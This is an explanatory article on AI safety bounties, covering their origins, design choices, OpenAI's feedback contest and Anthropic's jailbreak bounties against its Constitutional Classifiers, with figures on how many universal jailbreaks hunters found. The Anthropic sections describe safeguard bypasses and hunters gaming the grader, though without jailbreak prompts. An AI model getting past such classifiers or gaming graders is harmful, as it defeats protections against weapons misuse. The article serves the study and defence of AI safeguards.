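# Safety bounties: paying outsiders to report unsafe AI behavior

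## What is a safety bounty, and where did the idea come from?

A safety bounty is a reward that an AI company offers to outsiders for showing that one of its systems behaves unsafely or that the system's safeguards fail. It is modeled on the bug bounty, an organization's standing offer to pay outsiders who find security flaws in its software and report them privately. Large software companies have run bug bounties for more than a decade. In 2020 a group of researchers proposed that AI developers try something similar for unsafe behavior, and two of the leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, run such programs in 2026. The main difference is that a safety bounty can pay out when nobody has broken into anything. An AI model's code can run correctly, on servers nobody has tampered with, and the model can still do something its makers said it would refuse to do.

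### How a bug bounty works

A bug bounty begins with a scope, a published list of the systems outsiders may test and the kinds of flaws the company will pay for. A careful company adds rules of conduct (no deleting data, no knocking services offline) and a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. In *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners in Japan, Britain and the Netherlands advise companies to make the scope as broad as they can, because attackers ignore its limits.

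A hunter, someone who looks for flaws in the hope of a bounty, then finds one and reports it, ideally with a small demonstration that lets the company's engineers reproduce it. The engineers triage the reports, checking whether each one is real, new and serious. Reports that are invalid, out of scope or of negligible impact earn nothing, according to *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), which examines why reviewers reject reports. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) found in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* that most reports to Google never produce a bug that a product team has to deal with.

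The remaining reports get a severity rating. One widely used scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, runs from 0 to 10. US federal agencies sort flaws into five grades, P1 to P5, and tie the payout to the grade, according to CISA's *VDP Platform Bug Bounty Fact Sheet* (2025). Only the first person to report a valid flaw gets paid. The company also repairs the flaw, in some programs before paying, and then discloses it to the public on a date agreed with the person who reported it. Telling the developer first and publishing later, under agreed terms, is called coordinated disclosure.

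In *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024) describe bounties as a way for a company to help honest hackers find flaws in its software before malicious ones do. Complex software always ships with some severe flaws, and a bounty makes honest hackers search harder for them. Because payment depends on private reporting, the company also gains some control over when a flaw becomes public. It pays only for results, so it replaces part of an open-ended loss with a bounded expense. In their model, this raises the company's profit whenever a bounty is feasible, but they see bounties as a complement to internal testing and warn that the benefits depend on the company's capacity to check reports and release fixes.

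There is decent evidence that larger rewards bring better reports. In July 2024 Google roughly tripled the top rewards in its main program, from $31,337 to $101,010 for flaws in the most sensitive systems. Wang and colleagues compared the 18 months before with the six months after. Reports of exceptional quality rose from 1.5 a month to 4.7, and reports of flaws in the most sensitive systems also rose sharply. The total number of bugs reported rose by about 37%, but the analysis does not clearly separate the effect of the money from an existing trend. For bugs of high or critical severity, the average payment more than tripled while the number rose by 55%, so the monthly bill was about five times as large. The number of newcomers hardly changed. Google got more attention from its existing experts, plus a small group of very productive new ones, but one can't rule out that something else changed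 in the same months.

That study stops at the end of 2024 because in 2025 hunters began sending in reports written with AI tools. Many of the reports were worthless, and reviewers at some programs struggled to keep up.

### What sets a safety bounty apart

Suppose a company sells access to a chatbot, and a hunter discovers that a fault in the website lets one customer read another's conversations. That report would earn a bug bounty. Now suppose a hunter with an ordinary account shows how to get the chatbot to give detailed help with a biological weapon, which it should refuse. A security team could properly close this report as out of scope, because no data has leaked and the website works. Safety bounties exist to pay for such reports. If the hunter had instead shown that the chatbot rates the same job application lower under a woman's name, the report would suit a bias bounty, a reward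 for showing that an AI system treats groups of people unfairly.

Safety bounties also overlap with red teaming, in which employees or hired experts make an organized attempt to get a system to fail. The company picks the red teamers, tells them where to look, and pays them whether or not they find anything. Bounty hunters choose their own targets within the program's scope and risk earning nothing. Bounties are less similar to auditing, in which an auditor checks an organization's conduct against a set of principles, rules or norms, often with privileged access to private information, and can judge that conduct as a whole. A bounty program produces reports of individual failures, and which failures it finds depends on who happened to look.

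### The first proposals

Researchers were discussing the idea by 2018. Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin had chaired a workshop in Oxford the year before on malicious uses of AI, and in the research agenda that came out of it, they and their co-authors raised three questions about bounties without answering them. They asked whether existing bug bounties could cover flaws specific to AI, whether anyone should expect or encourage AI vendors to offer their own bounties, and whether a government or charity could pay when the vendor couldn't or wouldn't, as with free software that academics maintain.

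JB Rubinovitz (2018) made a more definite proposal in *Bias Bounty Programs as a Method of Combatting Bias in AI*, suggesting that large companies which already paid for reports of security flaws should pay for reports of bias too. Companies kept releasing biased systems, and the only penalty was bad press. The people affected might get an apology if a journalist took an interest. An average company's security bounties were $100 to $1,000, and Google had paid out $3 million in 2016. Rubinovitz expected many false reports and a reluctance to hire people to sort them, and thought that governments could mandate bounties, most easily for software they used themselves. Rubinovitz wrote only briefly about the hardest question, which is what counts as bias. The company would decide, in line with its own values. It would therefore owe nothing for a report of a pattern it did not regard as bias, which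 is awkward in a scheme meant to hold companies to account.

The lawyer Amit Elazari made a similar proposal in *The Algorithmic Bug Bounty* (Elazari, 2018), a set of conference slides calling for outsiders to hunt "bias bugs" at scale under legal safe harbors. The slides quote Facebook's terms of service, which forbade automated data collection and false accounts. Both are standard tools for testing from outside how an algorithm treats different people.

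### The 2020 recommendation

Later work usually starts from a proposal in a short section of *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a long report whose 59 authors include Rubinovitz. AI companies had published many ethics principles, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether the companies kept to them. The report therefore collects ten mechanisms, including bounties, that would let other people check what developers claim about their systems.

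According to the report, people with no tie to a developer have too little incentive to look for bias and safety problems in its systems, and no formal process for reporting the ones they find. Until then, journalists and civil society groups had done much of this work, and some users had complained on social media. Some problems take serious effort to uncover, and the report cites the work of Ziad Obermeyer and co-authors, who found racial bias in an algorithm that affected millions of patients. Brundage and colleagues reasoned that if companies were more open about possible faults and paid people for raising them, users might go to the company before the press. They saw some evidence for this in the millions of dollars that companies had already paid out in security bounties.

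So they recommended that AI developers pilot bias and safety bounties. "Pilot" is the right word for the level of confidence. Their examples of safety also belong to the research of the time: whether a learning system can try out new actions without doing damage, and whether it still works when its inputs stop resembling its training data. They listed six issues that any such program would have to settle:

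- how much to pay for problems of different scale and severity;
- how to solicit and evaluate submissions;
- how to disclose the problems in good time;
- what interface people should use to report problems in a system already in use;
- how to handle the reported bugs and deploy fixes;
- how to avoid creating perverse incentives.

Software companies had working answers to most of these questions, but those answers depended on things AI lacked, such as an accepted severity scale.

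The report gives two warnings that still apply. First, a badly specified bounty may draw people into work that earns rewards but does little for safety, harming the field's supply of talent. Second, the community of bounty hunters may be too small to give strong assurance. Some properties of a system are hard to discover even when money is offered, so a lack of reports could mean that the system is safe or that too few people know where to look. The report claims only that bounties might increase scrutiny compared with having no bounties.

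They also concede that the analogy with computer security is imperfect. Security researchers have norms for handling flaws that the developer does not yet know about, though no consensus. A common norm gives the vendor a fixed period to respond before the finder goes public. AI had no comparable norms in 2020. A single set might not be enough, because problems such as bias and dangerous experimentation by a learning system have different causes, risks and fixes. The right approach to each would depend on how fixable the problem is and what is at stake.

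A software company pays for a bug report so that it can fix the flaw. An AI developer may have no ready way to fix a flaw in its system, but Brundage and colleagues argue that the report can still be worth buying. Accurate documentation of a system's limits is valuable to its users, and developers often don't claim that their systems are fully robust. For example, a hospital that knows its diagnostic tool does badly on one group of patients can send those patients to a doctor, even if nobody can fix the tool this year.

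The argument is sound for a case like that one. It is much weaker when the flaw lets people bypass a safeguard, because publishing the details helps the people the safeguard was meant to stop. The authors seem aware of this, since they add that some cases call for more care, such as a flaw in a model that many products already use. They do not say what that care would involve.

OpenAI, Brundage's employer at the time, said it would look to adopt several of the ten mechanisms but did not say which. A year later, Avin, Belfield and colleagues noted in a follow-up, *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021), that bug bounties grew out of an antagonistic relationship between software vendors and the people who found holes in their products. They added that, even with bounties, the burden remains on developers, who should put more resources into finding problems before release.

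### Twitter's trial, and what followed

By then one company, Twitter, had tried it. In 2020, users complained that Twitter's tool for cropping pictures in previews favored white faces over Black ones. Twitter studied the tool, found racial and gender bias, and partly withdrew it. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the company's machine learning ethics team, had been thinking about a bias bounty since visiting the hacker conference DEF CON three years earlier, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021).

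The contest ran from July 30 to August 6, 2021. Entrants received the model, which predicts where people will look first in a picture, and the code that crops around that point. They had to demonstrate a harm that Twitter's own study had missed. Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021) kept the contest separate from the company's security program, which would close any bias report it received as not applicable.

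Four judges scored the entries with a rubric. In Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021), Chowdhury said the rubric was the toughest part of the project. Researchers had written plenty about types of harm, but the team found very little that itemized them and assigned each a value. Twitter's rubric gave more points for harms that arise from ordinary pictures than for harms that need a doctored one. It adjusted the score for factors including severity, the number of people affected and the quality of the evidence.

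The prizes totaled $7,000: $3,500 for first place, $500 for third, and $1,000 each for second place, the most innovative entry and the most generalizable entry. The winner, a graduate student named Bogdan Kulynych, generated realistic faces that differed in particular features and checked which ones Twitter's cropping tool favored. It favored people who looked slim, young and light-skinned, with stereotypically feminine features. Other entrants showed that the tool sometimes cropped out people with grey hair or in wheelchairs, and that it favored Latin script over Arabic, according to The Next Web's *Twitter's image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021). These are good results for that much money and a week's wait. Kulynych admitted that a week was too short for rigor but thought the trade worthwhile, since a rough early warning is better than waiting years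 for proof. Kulynych also thought bounties would miss many algorithmic harms however large the prizes, because those harms come from design choices rather than mistakes, and a company that profits from a feature doesn't want to fix it.

*The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) collects other criticisms of the contest. The Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against harmful AI, objected that giving extra points for the number of people affected would steer hunters away from harms to small groups, such as trans people. It also faulted Twitter for not publishing the winners' scores. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch pointed out that the cropping tool was relatively unimportant, while the algorithms behind the timeline and the advertising stayed closed. About 25 entrants received nothing. The contest was a fairly gentle test for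 Twitter, because the company had already admitted the tool was flawed and had little left to lose by opening it up.

The market research firm Forrester predicted that many major companies would offer bias bounties or something like them in 2022, but they did not. Kucenko and colleagues searched for programs up to November 2024 and found five. All were American, and all were time-limited contests, whereas bug bounties are usually standing offers. The organizers of Twitter's contest founded a nonprofit, Bias Buccaneers, and put up $16,000 in 2022, but the contest was to build a model that labels faces. Kucenko and colleagues found no public record of who won. Chowdhury's later organization, Humane Intelligence, ran three contests with prizes of about $10,000 each, and the security platform Bugcrowd began selling private bias assessments to its customers.

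The US Department of Defense came closest to the original idea. In 2024 it offered $24,000 to members of the American public who could find bias in a language model through an ordinary chat window, without coding. The winner, a security professional named Keith Hoodlet, showed that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men. The model was open-source, however, and Twitter remained the only company in the survey to have offered a bias bounty on its own AI tool. Kayser-Bril's explanation is that security bounties pay well because companies face clear financial and regulatory pressure to fix security flaws, whereas the people an algorithm treats unfairly are mostly not its owner's paying customers, and regulators seldom step in for them.

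## How should a safety bounty be designed, and is it worth running?

The 2020 recommendation left open how a safety bounty should work in practice. Patrick Levermore addressed this question in *AI Safety Bounties*, a report written for the think tank Rethink Priorities between January and June 2023. Levermore interviewed eleven people, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and HackerOne, a platform that runs bug bounties for other companies. The other main sources were the proposal by Brundage and co-authors, a 2022 report by the Algorithmic Justice League, and a small contest that OpenAI had just held. By Levermore's count, only Twitter and OpenAI had run bounties for AI harms, so there was little evidence to draw on, and Levermore acknowledges that much of the report is personal judgment.

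Levermore concluded that organizations worried about catastrophic AI risk should try safety bounties. Each program would require $50,000 to $500,000 and one to six months of staff time. Most of the expected benefit is indirect. A single report would rarely make a system safer, but many reports could show a developer which attacks are easiest, give policymakers vivid examples of AI going wrong, and help identify people who are good at testing. Outsiders also have less reason than salaried testers to go easy on the company. Adam Gleave, who runs the research organization FAR AI, counted this among the biggest advantages.

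Levermore expected safety bounties to achieve less than bug bounties, mainly because a software company can often patch a flaw at once, while many AI problems can't be fixed until the next model. Levermore was also not confident that bounties would stay beneficial as models grew more capable, because accidents and the spread of dangerous knowledge might at some point outweigh the gains. Organizers should therefore review the danger every year and stop if it becomes too great. The report doesn't compare bounties in any depth with other uses of the same staff, such as auditing. "Worth trialing" is a fairly low bar, since a trial is cheap, the organizer can halt it, and in 2023 almost any result would have been informative.

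### The choices an organizer faces

Levermore's list of choices builds on the "design levers" in the Algorithmic Justice League's report. Josh Kenway and four colleagues at the League wrote the report after interviewing people who run bounties and studying how security researchers disclose flaws, according to AIhub's *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms?* (2022). The levers include whether the target company has agreed to the testing, how the organizer pays hunters, who may take part, how long the program lasts, and how much of the system hunters can see. Kucenko and colleagues later used the levers to compare bias bounties. Levermore thought the most important choices were the prize criteria, who runs the program, the level of access, and disclosure.

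The prize criteria are the first design choice because they largely determine the size of the prizes. An organizer can publish a list of dangerous capabilities, such as a model copying itself to another computer, and pay anyone who shows that a model has one. It can list outputs that the developer has trained the model to refuse to produce, and pay anyone who gets the model to produce one. Or it can invite people to report whatever worries them and let a panel choose the winners.

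Precise criteria permit large prizes because both sides know in advance what would win. If the target is fixed, a skilled researcher can decide whether a month's work is worth a chance at $100,000. If a panel judges the entries, the researcher has to bet both on finding something and on the judges liking it. Organizers of other AI prizes told Levermore that established researchers are reluctant to trust subjective judging. The target also has to be hard, because a large prize for something broad and easy to find could empty the organizer's budget. For example, "any reply containing an insult" is precise, but no organizer could afford to pay $100,000 for each one.

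Google's bug bounty, where larger rewards brought better reports, has precise criteria of this kind. Wang and colleagues describe its published table, which sets a maximum reward for each type of flaw in each class of system.

A precise target covers only failures somebody has already imagined. New models behave in ways their developers did not predict, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argues that a large pool of outside contributors is useful for exploring them. Gleave suggested a compromise that works like a grant application. A bounty hunter proposes a fault to demonstrate, such as a chatbot flattering users more or less depending on their apparent gender, and the organizer sets the payment before the work starts. This removes most of the uncertainty about payment, but an expert has to review every proposal.

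Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute also favor clear targets. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports their advice that participants should know what counts as success, and that developers should deal with the weaknesses they can find themselves before launching a program.

A developer that runs its own bounty can act on reports directly and grant deeper access, but its own employees decide whether its product has failed. An independent organizer avoids that conflict but needs outside money and the developer's cooperation. Platforms such as HackerOne have the infrastructure to run bounties but lack AI expertise. The Algorithmic Justice League adds that their business models tend to make them favor the companies being tested, for instance on whether a report may become public. Levermore thought governments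 might earn more trust from developers but would know less about AI safety. Expertise is now less of a concern, at least in Britain, where the AI Security Institute has since evaluated the safeguards of leading models and helped judge the Gray Swan red-teaming challenge, according to Professional Security.

Giving bounty hunters ordinary access, through a chat window or an API, costs the developer almost nothing extra. Deeper access might let them retrain the model slightly or watch its internal activity. Levermore expected deeper access to produce better findings but also to increase the risk that company secrets or the model itself would leak.

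Levermore wanted organizers to publish reports by default, with dangerous details removed, and to announce that policy before the first report arrives. A developer that has already seen embarrassing results will be tempted to keep them private. The League's researchers had also asked for a guarantee of some public disclosure.

### The ChatGPT Feedback Contest

Most of the direct evidence came from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Feedback Contest*, which opened on November 30, 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, and closed at the end of December. It offered up to 20 prizes, each worth $500 in credits for using OpenAI's models. Three employees judged the entries on three equally weighted criteria: what an entry revealed about harm in ordinary, non-adversarial use, how new it was, and whether it pointed to better ways of collecting feedback from more people. The last criterion, worth a third of the score,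 did not depend on finding a fault.

OpenAI's contest received about 1,500 entries. One researcher told Levermore that none of them gave OpenAI's researchers valuable new information. The entries added examples of known problems but revealed no new failure modes, and the researcher thought internal red teaming and independent audits had done better. The researcher mostly blamed the contest's setup, and next time would ask each entrant for a set of examples of a single fault. OpenAI's staff also spent only about two days on the criteria and a few more on judging. The whole contest took 1% to 10% of the time that went into outside red teaming and auditing of GPT-4. One person's view of a hurried contest with small prizes is weak evidence about what a well-funded bounty would find.

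The official rules provide for 20 prizes of $500, or $10,000 at most. Levermore correctly gives $10,000 in the Rethink Priorities report, but Seger and colleagues, who include Levermore, cite the same rules and put the total at $20,000.

Dividing $10,000 by 1,500 entries gives about $7 each. Levermore compares this with HackerOne, where companies paid out about $57 million in 2021 and a million people had registered, which Levermore rounds to about $50 per hunter. Levermore suggests that these figures make bounties look like a cheap way to find new testers.

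The comparison is weak. The rules let one person submit any number of entries, so $7 is not the amount per participant. The HackerOne figure divides one year's payments by all registered accounts, but fewer than 1% of accounts have ever earned a cash prize. If that was already true in 2021, the $57 million went to fewer than 10,000 accounts, averaging more than $5,700 each.

Even a correct price per participant would measure only participation. Another 10,000 worthless entries would have pushed OpenAI's figure below $1 and given the judges weeks of extra reading. Estimating the safety gained requires knowing how many new problems the hunters found (apparently none in the ChatGPT contest), how many of them the developer fixed, and what it would have cost to find them another way.

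### Three programs and their costs

Levermore recommends three types of program, in the order shown here from left to right.

| | Public bounty on dangerous capabilities | Contest judged by a panel | Vetted hunters testing private systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizer | Independent evaluator | AI developer | AI developer, often with a bounty platform |
| What wins | A capability past a published threshold | Whatever the panel finds most useful | Flexible |
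| Access | Public | Public | Private, with extra tools |
| Largest single prize | $1 million | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected cost | $500,000 | $50,000 | $260,000 |
| Staff time | 4 months | 1 to 1.5 months | 4 to 6 months |

The staff time figures are ranges because the report's totals for the contest and the vetted program don't match the sums of their parts.

In the public bounty, an evaluator such as ARC Evals, a team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, would publish criteria for behavior it considers dangerous and has not yet seen. Anyone who got a model to meet the criteria would win the top prize. Near misses would earn smaller prizes, partly to spot talent. Levermore based the top prize on a rough comparison. Another researcher had suggested $10 million for a pilot prize in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and Levermore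 divided that by ten, to $1 million, because demonstrating a dangerous capability seemed less valuable. The $500,000 budget assumes that nobody wins the top prize. A single winner could cost twice that, so a sponsor would need the money in reserve.

In the panel contest, a developer invites people to make its model do things the developer has tried hard to prevent, such as writing a tutorial for a crime. The prizes mainly attract people who would have tried for fun. The public can easily understand the results, though Levermore expected developers to resist publishing them. OpenAI's current safety program offers prizes in this range. Tom Quinn, writing for the technology site DIGIT, reports a maximum of $7,500, compared with $100,000 in OpenAI's security program.

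Levermore probably underestimates the contest's cost. He allows two weeks for setting the criteria and judging the entries. If 1,500 entries arrived, as they did at OpenAI, the judges would have to read 150 every working day for the full two weeks, which would leave no time to write the criteria. The British agencies have since warned that sorting and managing such reports can be a significant burden.

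The program for vetted hunters borrows from Hack the Pentagon, a bug bounty run by the US Department of Defense. About 20 people would pass a skills test and a background check, sign a confidentiality agreement, and spend a week testing the developer's unreleased systems. Travel, lodging and other expenses would come to $60,000, and prizes would average about $10,000 per person. Since the organizer covers the hunters' stay whatever they find, this is close to red teaming with prizes added. Of the three programs, only this one might catch a problem before the public gets the model.

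### Could a bounty do harm?

A bounty could keep the public from learning about unsafe AI behavior. People who catch a chatbot misbehaving often post the evidence online for free, as users did in early 2023 with Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. Akash Wasil told Levermore that those posts did very little harm and got policymakers interested in AI risk. If a bounty pays only for private reports, some of these warnings will never appear. OpenAI, for example, had not released the entries to its own contest. Levermore answers that red teamers and auditors are more likely to keep quiet, because they have contracts and personal ties with the company. That is probably true, but a bounty could still silence people who would otherwise have posted their findings for free. Publishing reports by default is a better answer, provided the organizer keeps to it.

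Hunters may also cause the kind of harm they are looking for. ARC Evals runs its tests inside a closed virtual environment, but a careless hunter might let a model try to copy itself across the open internet or send fraudulent emails to real people. Hjalmar Wijk of ARC Evals worried that hunters would share techniques that others could misuse. To address these risks, Levermore proposes involving specialists in dangerous capabilities from the start and, for now, running only trials.

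Some people also fear that bounties teach skills that are later used for crime. Alex Rice, HackerOne's chief technology officer, called this exceptionally rare and pointed out that criminal groups already train their own hackers, though his company sells bounties and so has a stake in the question. Levermore found both sides plausible and deferred to the experience of bug bounties. The economic model in *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* implies that bounties improve a company's security but might also lead attackers to try harder.

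Rice also argued more generally that if a model could be dangerously misused, well-resourced people with bad intentions will probably discover how anyway, and a bounty only makes it more likely that someone honest does so first. This is convincing for ordinary software, where finding a flaw first lets the company fix it, but for AI it depends on how long the fix takes.

That time varies widely, judging by two government tests of OpenAI's systems that the law firm Burges Salmon describes. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for a user, that could let an attacker impersonate the user or take control of a session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and found more than a dozen weaknesses over repeated rounds. OpenAI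 responded by changing its products and enforcement and retraining its safety classifiers, separate AI systems that check a model's inputs and outputs and block harmful ones. These weaknesses could also be fixed, but finding and fixing them took sustained work by a government team with far more access than a bounty hunter gets.

If a repair takes months, the hunter and the company's reviewers will know about a dangerous flaw in a product that is still on sale. Rice's argument covers attackers skilled enough to find the flaw themselves, but a safeguard against biological weapons also has to stop people who lack that skill. A leaked report would reveal a flaw they could not have found alone.

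The problem is worse when no single company can fix the flaw. A universal jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards for a whole class of forbidden requests. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on the disclosure of security flaws, treats such findings as something companies have to coordinate on. Seger and colleagues point out that a developer who has released a model for anyone to download cannot make users install a safer version, and a malicious user has good reason to keep the old one.

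So Rice's reply is only partly right. A report of a flaw that nobody can fix quickly is still useful if the developer will respond in some other way. Levermore suggests that, when the stakes are high enough, the developer could shut off access to the model until it has a fix. That promise is expensive to make about a product with paying customers, and much easier to keep before release. This favors vetted hunters and private systems for the most serious dangers, even though Levermore ranks the public bounty first.

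## What do Anthropic and OpenAI pay for, and what have hunters found?

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer their largest safety rewards for a universal jailbreak that gets a model to answer a fixed set of questions about weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI also pays for reports of hijacked agents. Both companies work mostly with vetted hunters, the option Levermore ranked last of three. Anthropic has published detailed results, but OpenAI has published very little.

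### Anthropic's first test

Anthropic's first bounty was invite-only and covered safety problems in models it had already released. In August 2024 it expanded the program to test a safeguard it had not yet released. *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in a high-risk area, such as cybersecurity or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions.

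Anthropic chose such a narrow target because, as Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers*, someone without scientific training would need reliable, detailed answers at nearly every step of making such a weapon. A trick that works on only one question is therefore much less worrying than one that works on all of them.

The safeguard was a prototype of Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of classifiers that check the user's input and the model's reply. The second classifier reads the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway. Anthropic trains both on examples that a model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

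About 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405. Of these, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Over two months they tried to find a single jailbreak that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic told them how the system worked.

To grade the results, Sharma and colleagues had a model without safeguards answer each question and listed the key facts in its answers. Another model then checked how many of those facts the hunter had extracted. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. For most of the program, hunters could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed, which is more help than a real attacker would usually get.

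No hunter got passing answers to all ten questions. Of the 113 reports, nine contained passing answers to more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report had more than five passing answers, and the best hunter reached six only across several reports. Anthropic still paid out $95,000 because rewards rose with the number of questions answered, and that total includes almost $3,000 for surveys about working hours. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the hunters worked 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, which is why Anthropic usually gives the figure as "over 3,000". On the central estimate, the hunters earned about $20 an hour.

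Whether any hunter found a universal jailbreak depends on how much detail an answer needs to count. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on the vast majority of questions in a field, and the nine best reports might come close to that at the half-detail standard. The researchers think those scores are too generous, because the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the grading and contained less useful information than their scores implied. Hunters whose pay depends on a score will try to raise the score, which is a mild case of the perverse incentives that Brundage and colleagues had listed as a problem to settle.

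One report seemed to succeed on all ten questions because an ordinary software error had let a short stretch of text through after the classifier flagged it. Sharma and colleagues reasonably left this out of their verdict on the classifiers, but an attacker could exploit a software error as well as a classifier failure.

### The usable system and the public demo

The prototype that the hunters attacked refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for the company to sell it. Sharma and colleagues also describe an improved version, with smaller classifiers trained to block information about chemical weapons. It raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing. In automated tests, it stopped more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. But the bounty hunters had not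 attacked this version, so their failure is evidence only about the prototype.

Anthropic next invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. The demo ran from February 3 to 10, 2025, and had eight levels, each with one question. Anthropic counted 339 participants, all of whom passed the first level, and estimated that they spent 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Anthropic offered no prize until the third day, when it announced $10,000 for the first person to clear all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

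No entrant cleared every level in the first five days, but four did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had used a universal jailbreak and that another had come close. The other two needed several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000, nearly twice what it had promised. A later company summary, Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, mentions one universal jailbreak in "a bug bounty program". This description fits the demo, since the invite-only test produced no universal jailbreaks.

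Anthropic gives two reasons why the demo was easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, while on a live service it could investigate users who repeatedly trigger them and then update the defense. The first reason is convincing. The second applies more to an attacker who spends days experimenting than to one who gets a finished jailbreak from a friend.

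### How much can a failed attack prove?

Suppose that each of the 183 active hunters had the same chance, p, of finding a universal jailbreak, and that they worked independently. The chance that all of them fail is then

(1 − p)^183.

If each hunter had a 1.6% chance of success, the chance of all 183 failing would be about 5%. A higher chance of success would make that even less likely, so statisticians would call 1.6% the 95% upper bound on each hunter's chance. A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of people who failed, gives almost the same answer, since 3/183 is about 1.6%.

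Even a chance that low is weak reassurance. If each hunter had a 1.6% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, a second group of 183 equally able hunters would have a 95% chance of finding at least one, and one may be enough because people can copy it.

The bound also applies only to people like those 183, working about as long for similar money against the same system. Hunters differ in ability, and the outcome depends heavily on the best few. Someone who expects to earn $20 an hour may give up after a week, while a well-funded team could keep going for months. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their hunters might have found more powerful attacks with stronger incentives, because answers only half as detailed as the unguarded model's could earn rewards. If the developer changes the classifiers, the model or the list of forbidden topics, the bound no longer applies.

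The public demo had more participants, a different system, fewer questions and faster feedback, and this time somebody succeeded. But one universal jailbreak among 339 participants is a rate of 0.3%, and the four who cleared every level make up 1.2%. Both figures are below 1.6%, so the demo's result would have been compatible with the earlier failure even if Anthropic had changed nothing. If the company had closed the demo after five days, it would have had a second null result.

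### Anthropic's later programs

In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) raised the top reward to $25,000 and invited hunters to test an updated, unreleased version of the classifiers, this time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The company was preparing the stronger protections that its safety policy requires for models that might help people make such weapons. The program closed on May 18. Four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a successor program on Claude Opus 4 and began accepting reports from people who had come across universal jailbreaks for biological threats on social media or forums. It ran another bounty before launching a later model, Claude Fable 5.

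*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports how hunters fared against four versions of the safeguard. Each test used eight questions and the same half-detail standard.

| Version of the safeguard | Model | Hunters' queries | Jailbreaks that answered at least six questions | Jailbreaks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
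| One classifier that reads both together | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap first check, stronger second check | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| First check uses the model's internal activity | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The hunters estimated that the four universal jailbreaks of the first version took an average of 27 hours each, and that the single universal jailbreak of the second version took 100 hours.

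The three newer versions look better than the first. Hunters found eight serious jailbreaks in 993,000 queries to them, compared with about 19 expected at the first version's rate. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards for the last two tests. The newest version has the lowest rate, with one serious jailbreak in 198,000 queries, but the previous version's rate would have produced only about 1.7, so the difference could easily be luck. Its clearer advantage is that it needs far less computing power than any earlier version. It refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic, which is less than the first version but slightly more than the second and third.

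Bounty hunters sent the third version more than half a million queries without finding a universal jailbreak. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that system, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. This is good evidence that a system can withstand a bounty and still be vulnerable to stronger attackers.

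Anthropic also changed the incentives over time. The top reward rose to $35,000, less universal jailbreaks earned less than before, and each especially detailed answer added 5%. Anthropic stopped giving hunters credits for its models, partly to prevent misuse. Cunningham and colleagues excluded from their counts anyone whose queries the classifiers rarely blocked, in case they had joined for the free access.

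### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI's bounties at first excluded model behavior. When the company opened its security bounty in April 2023, with rewards of up to $20,000, it sent reports about model safety to a separate form, saying such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*.

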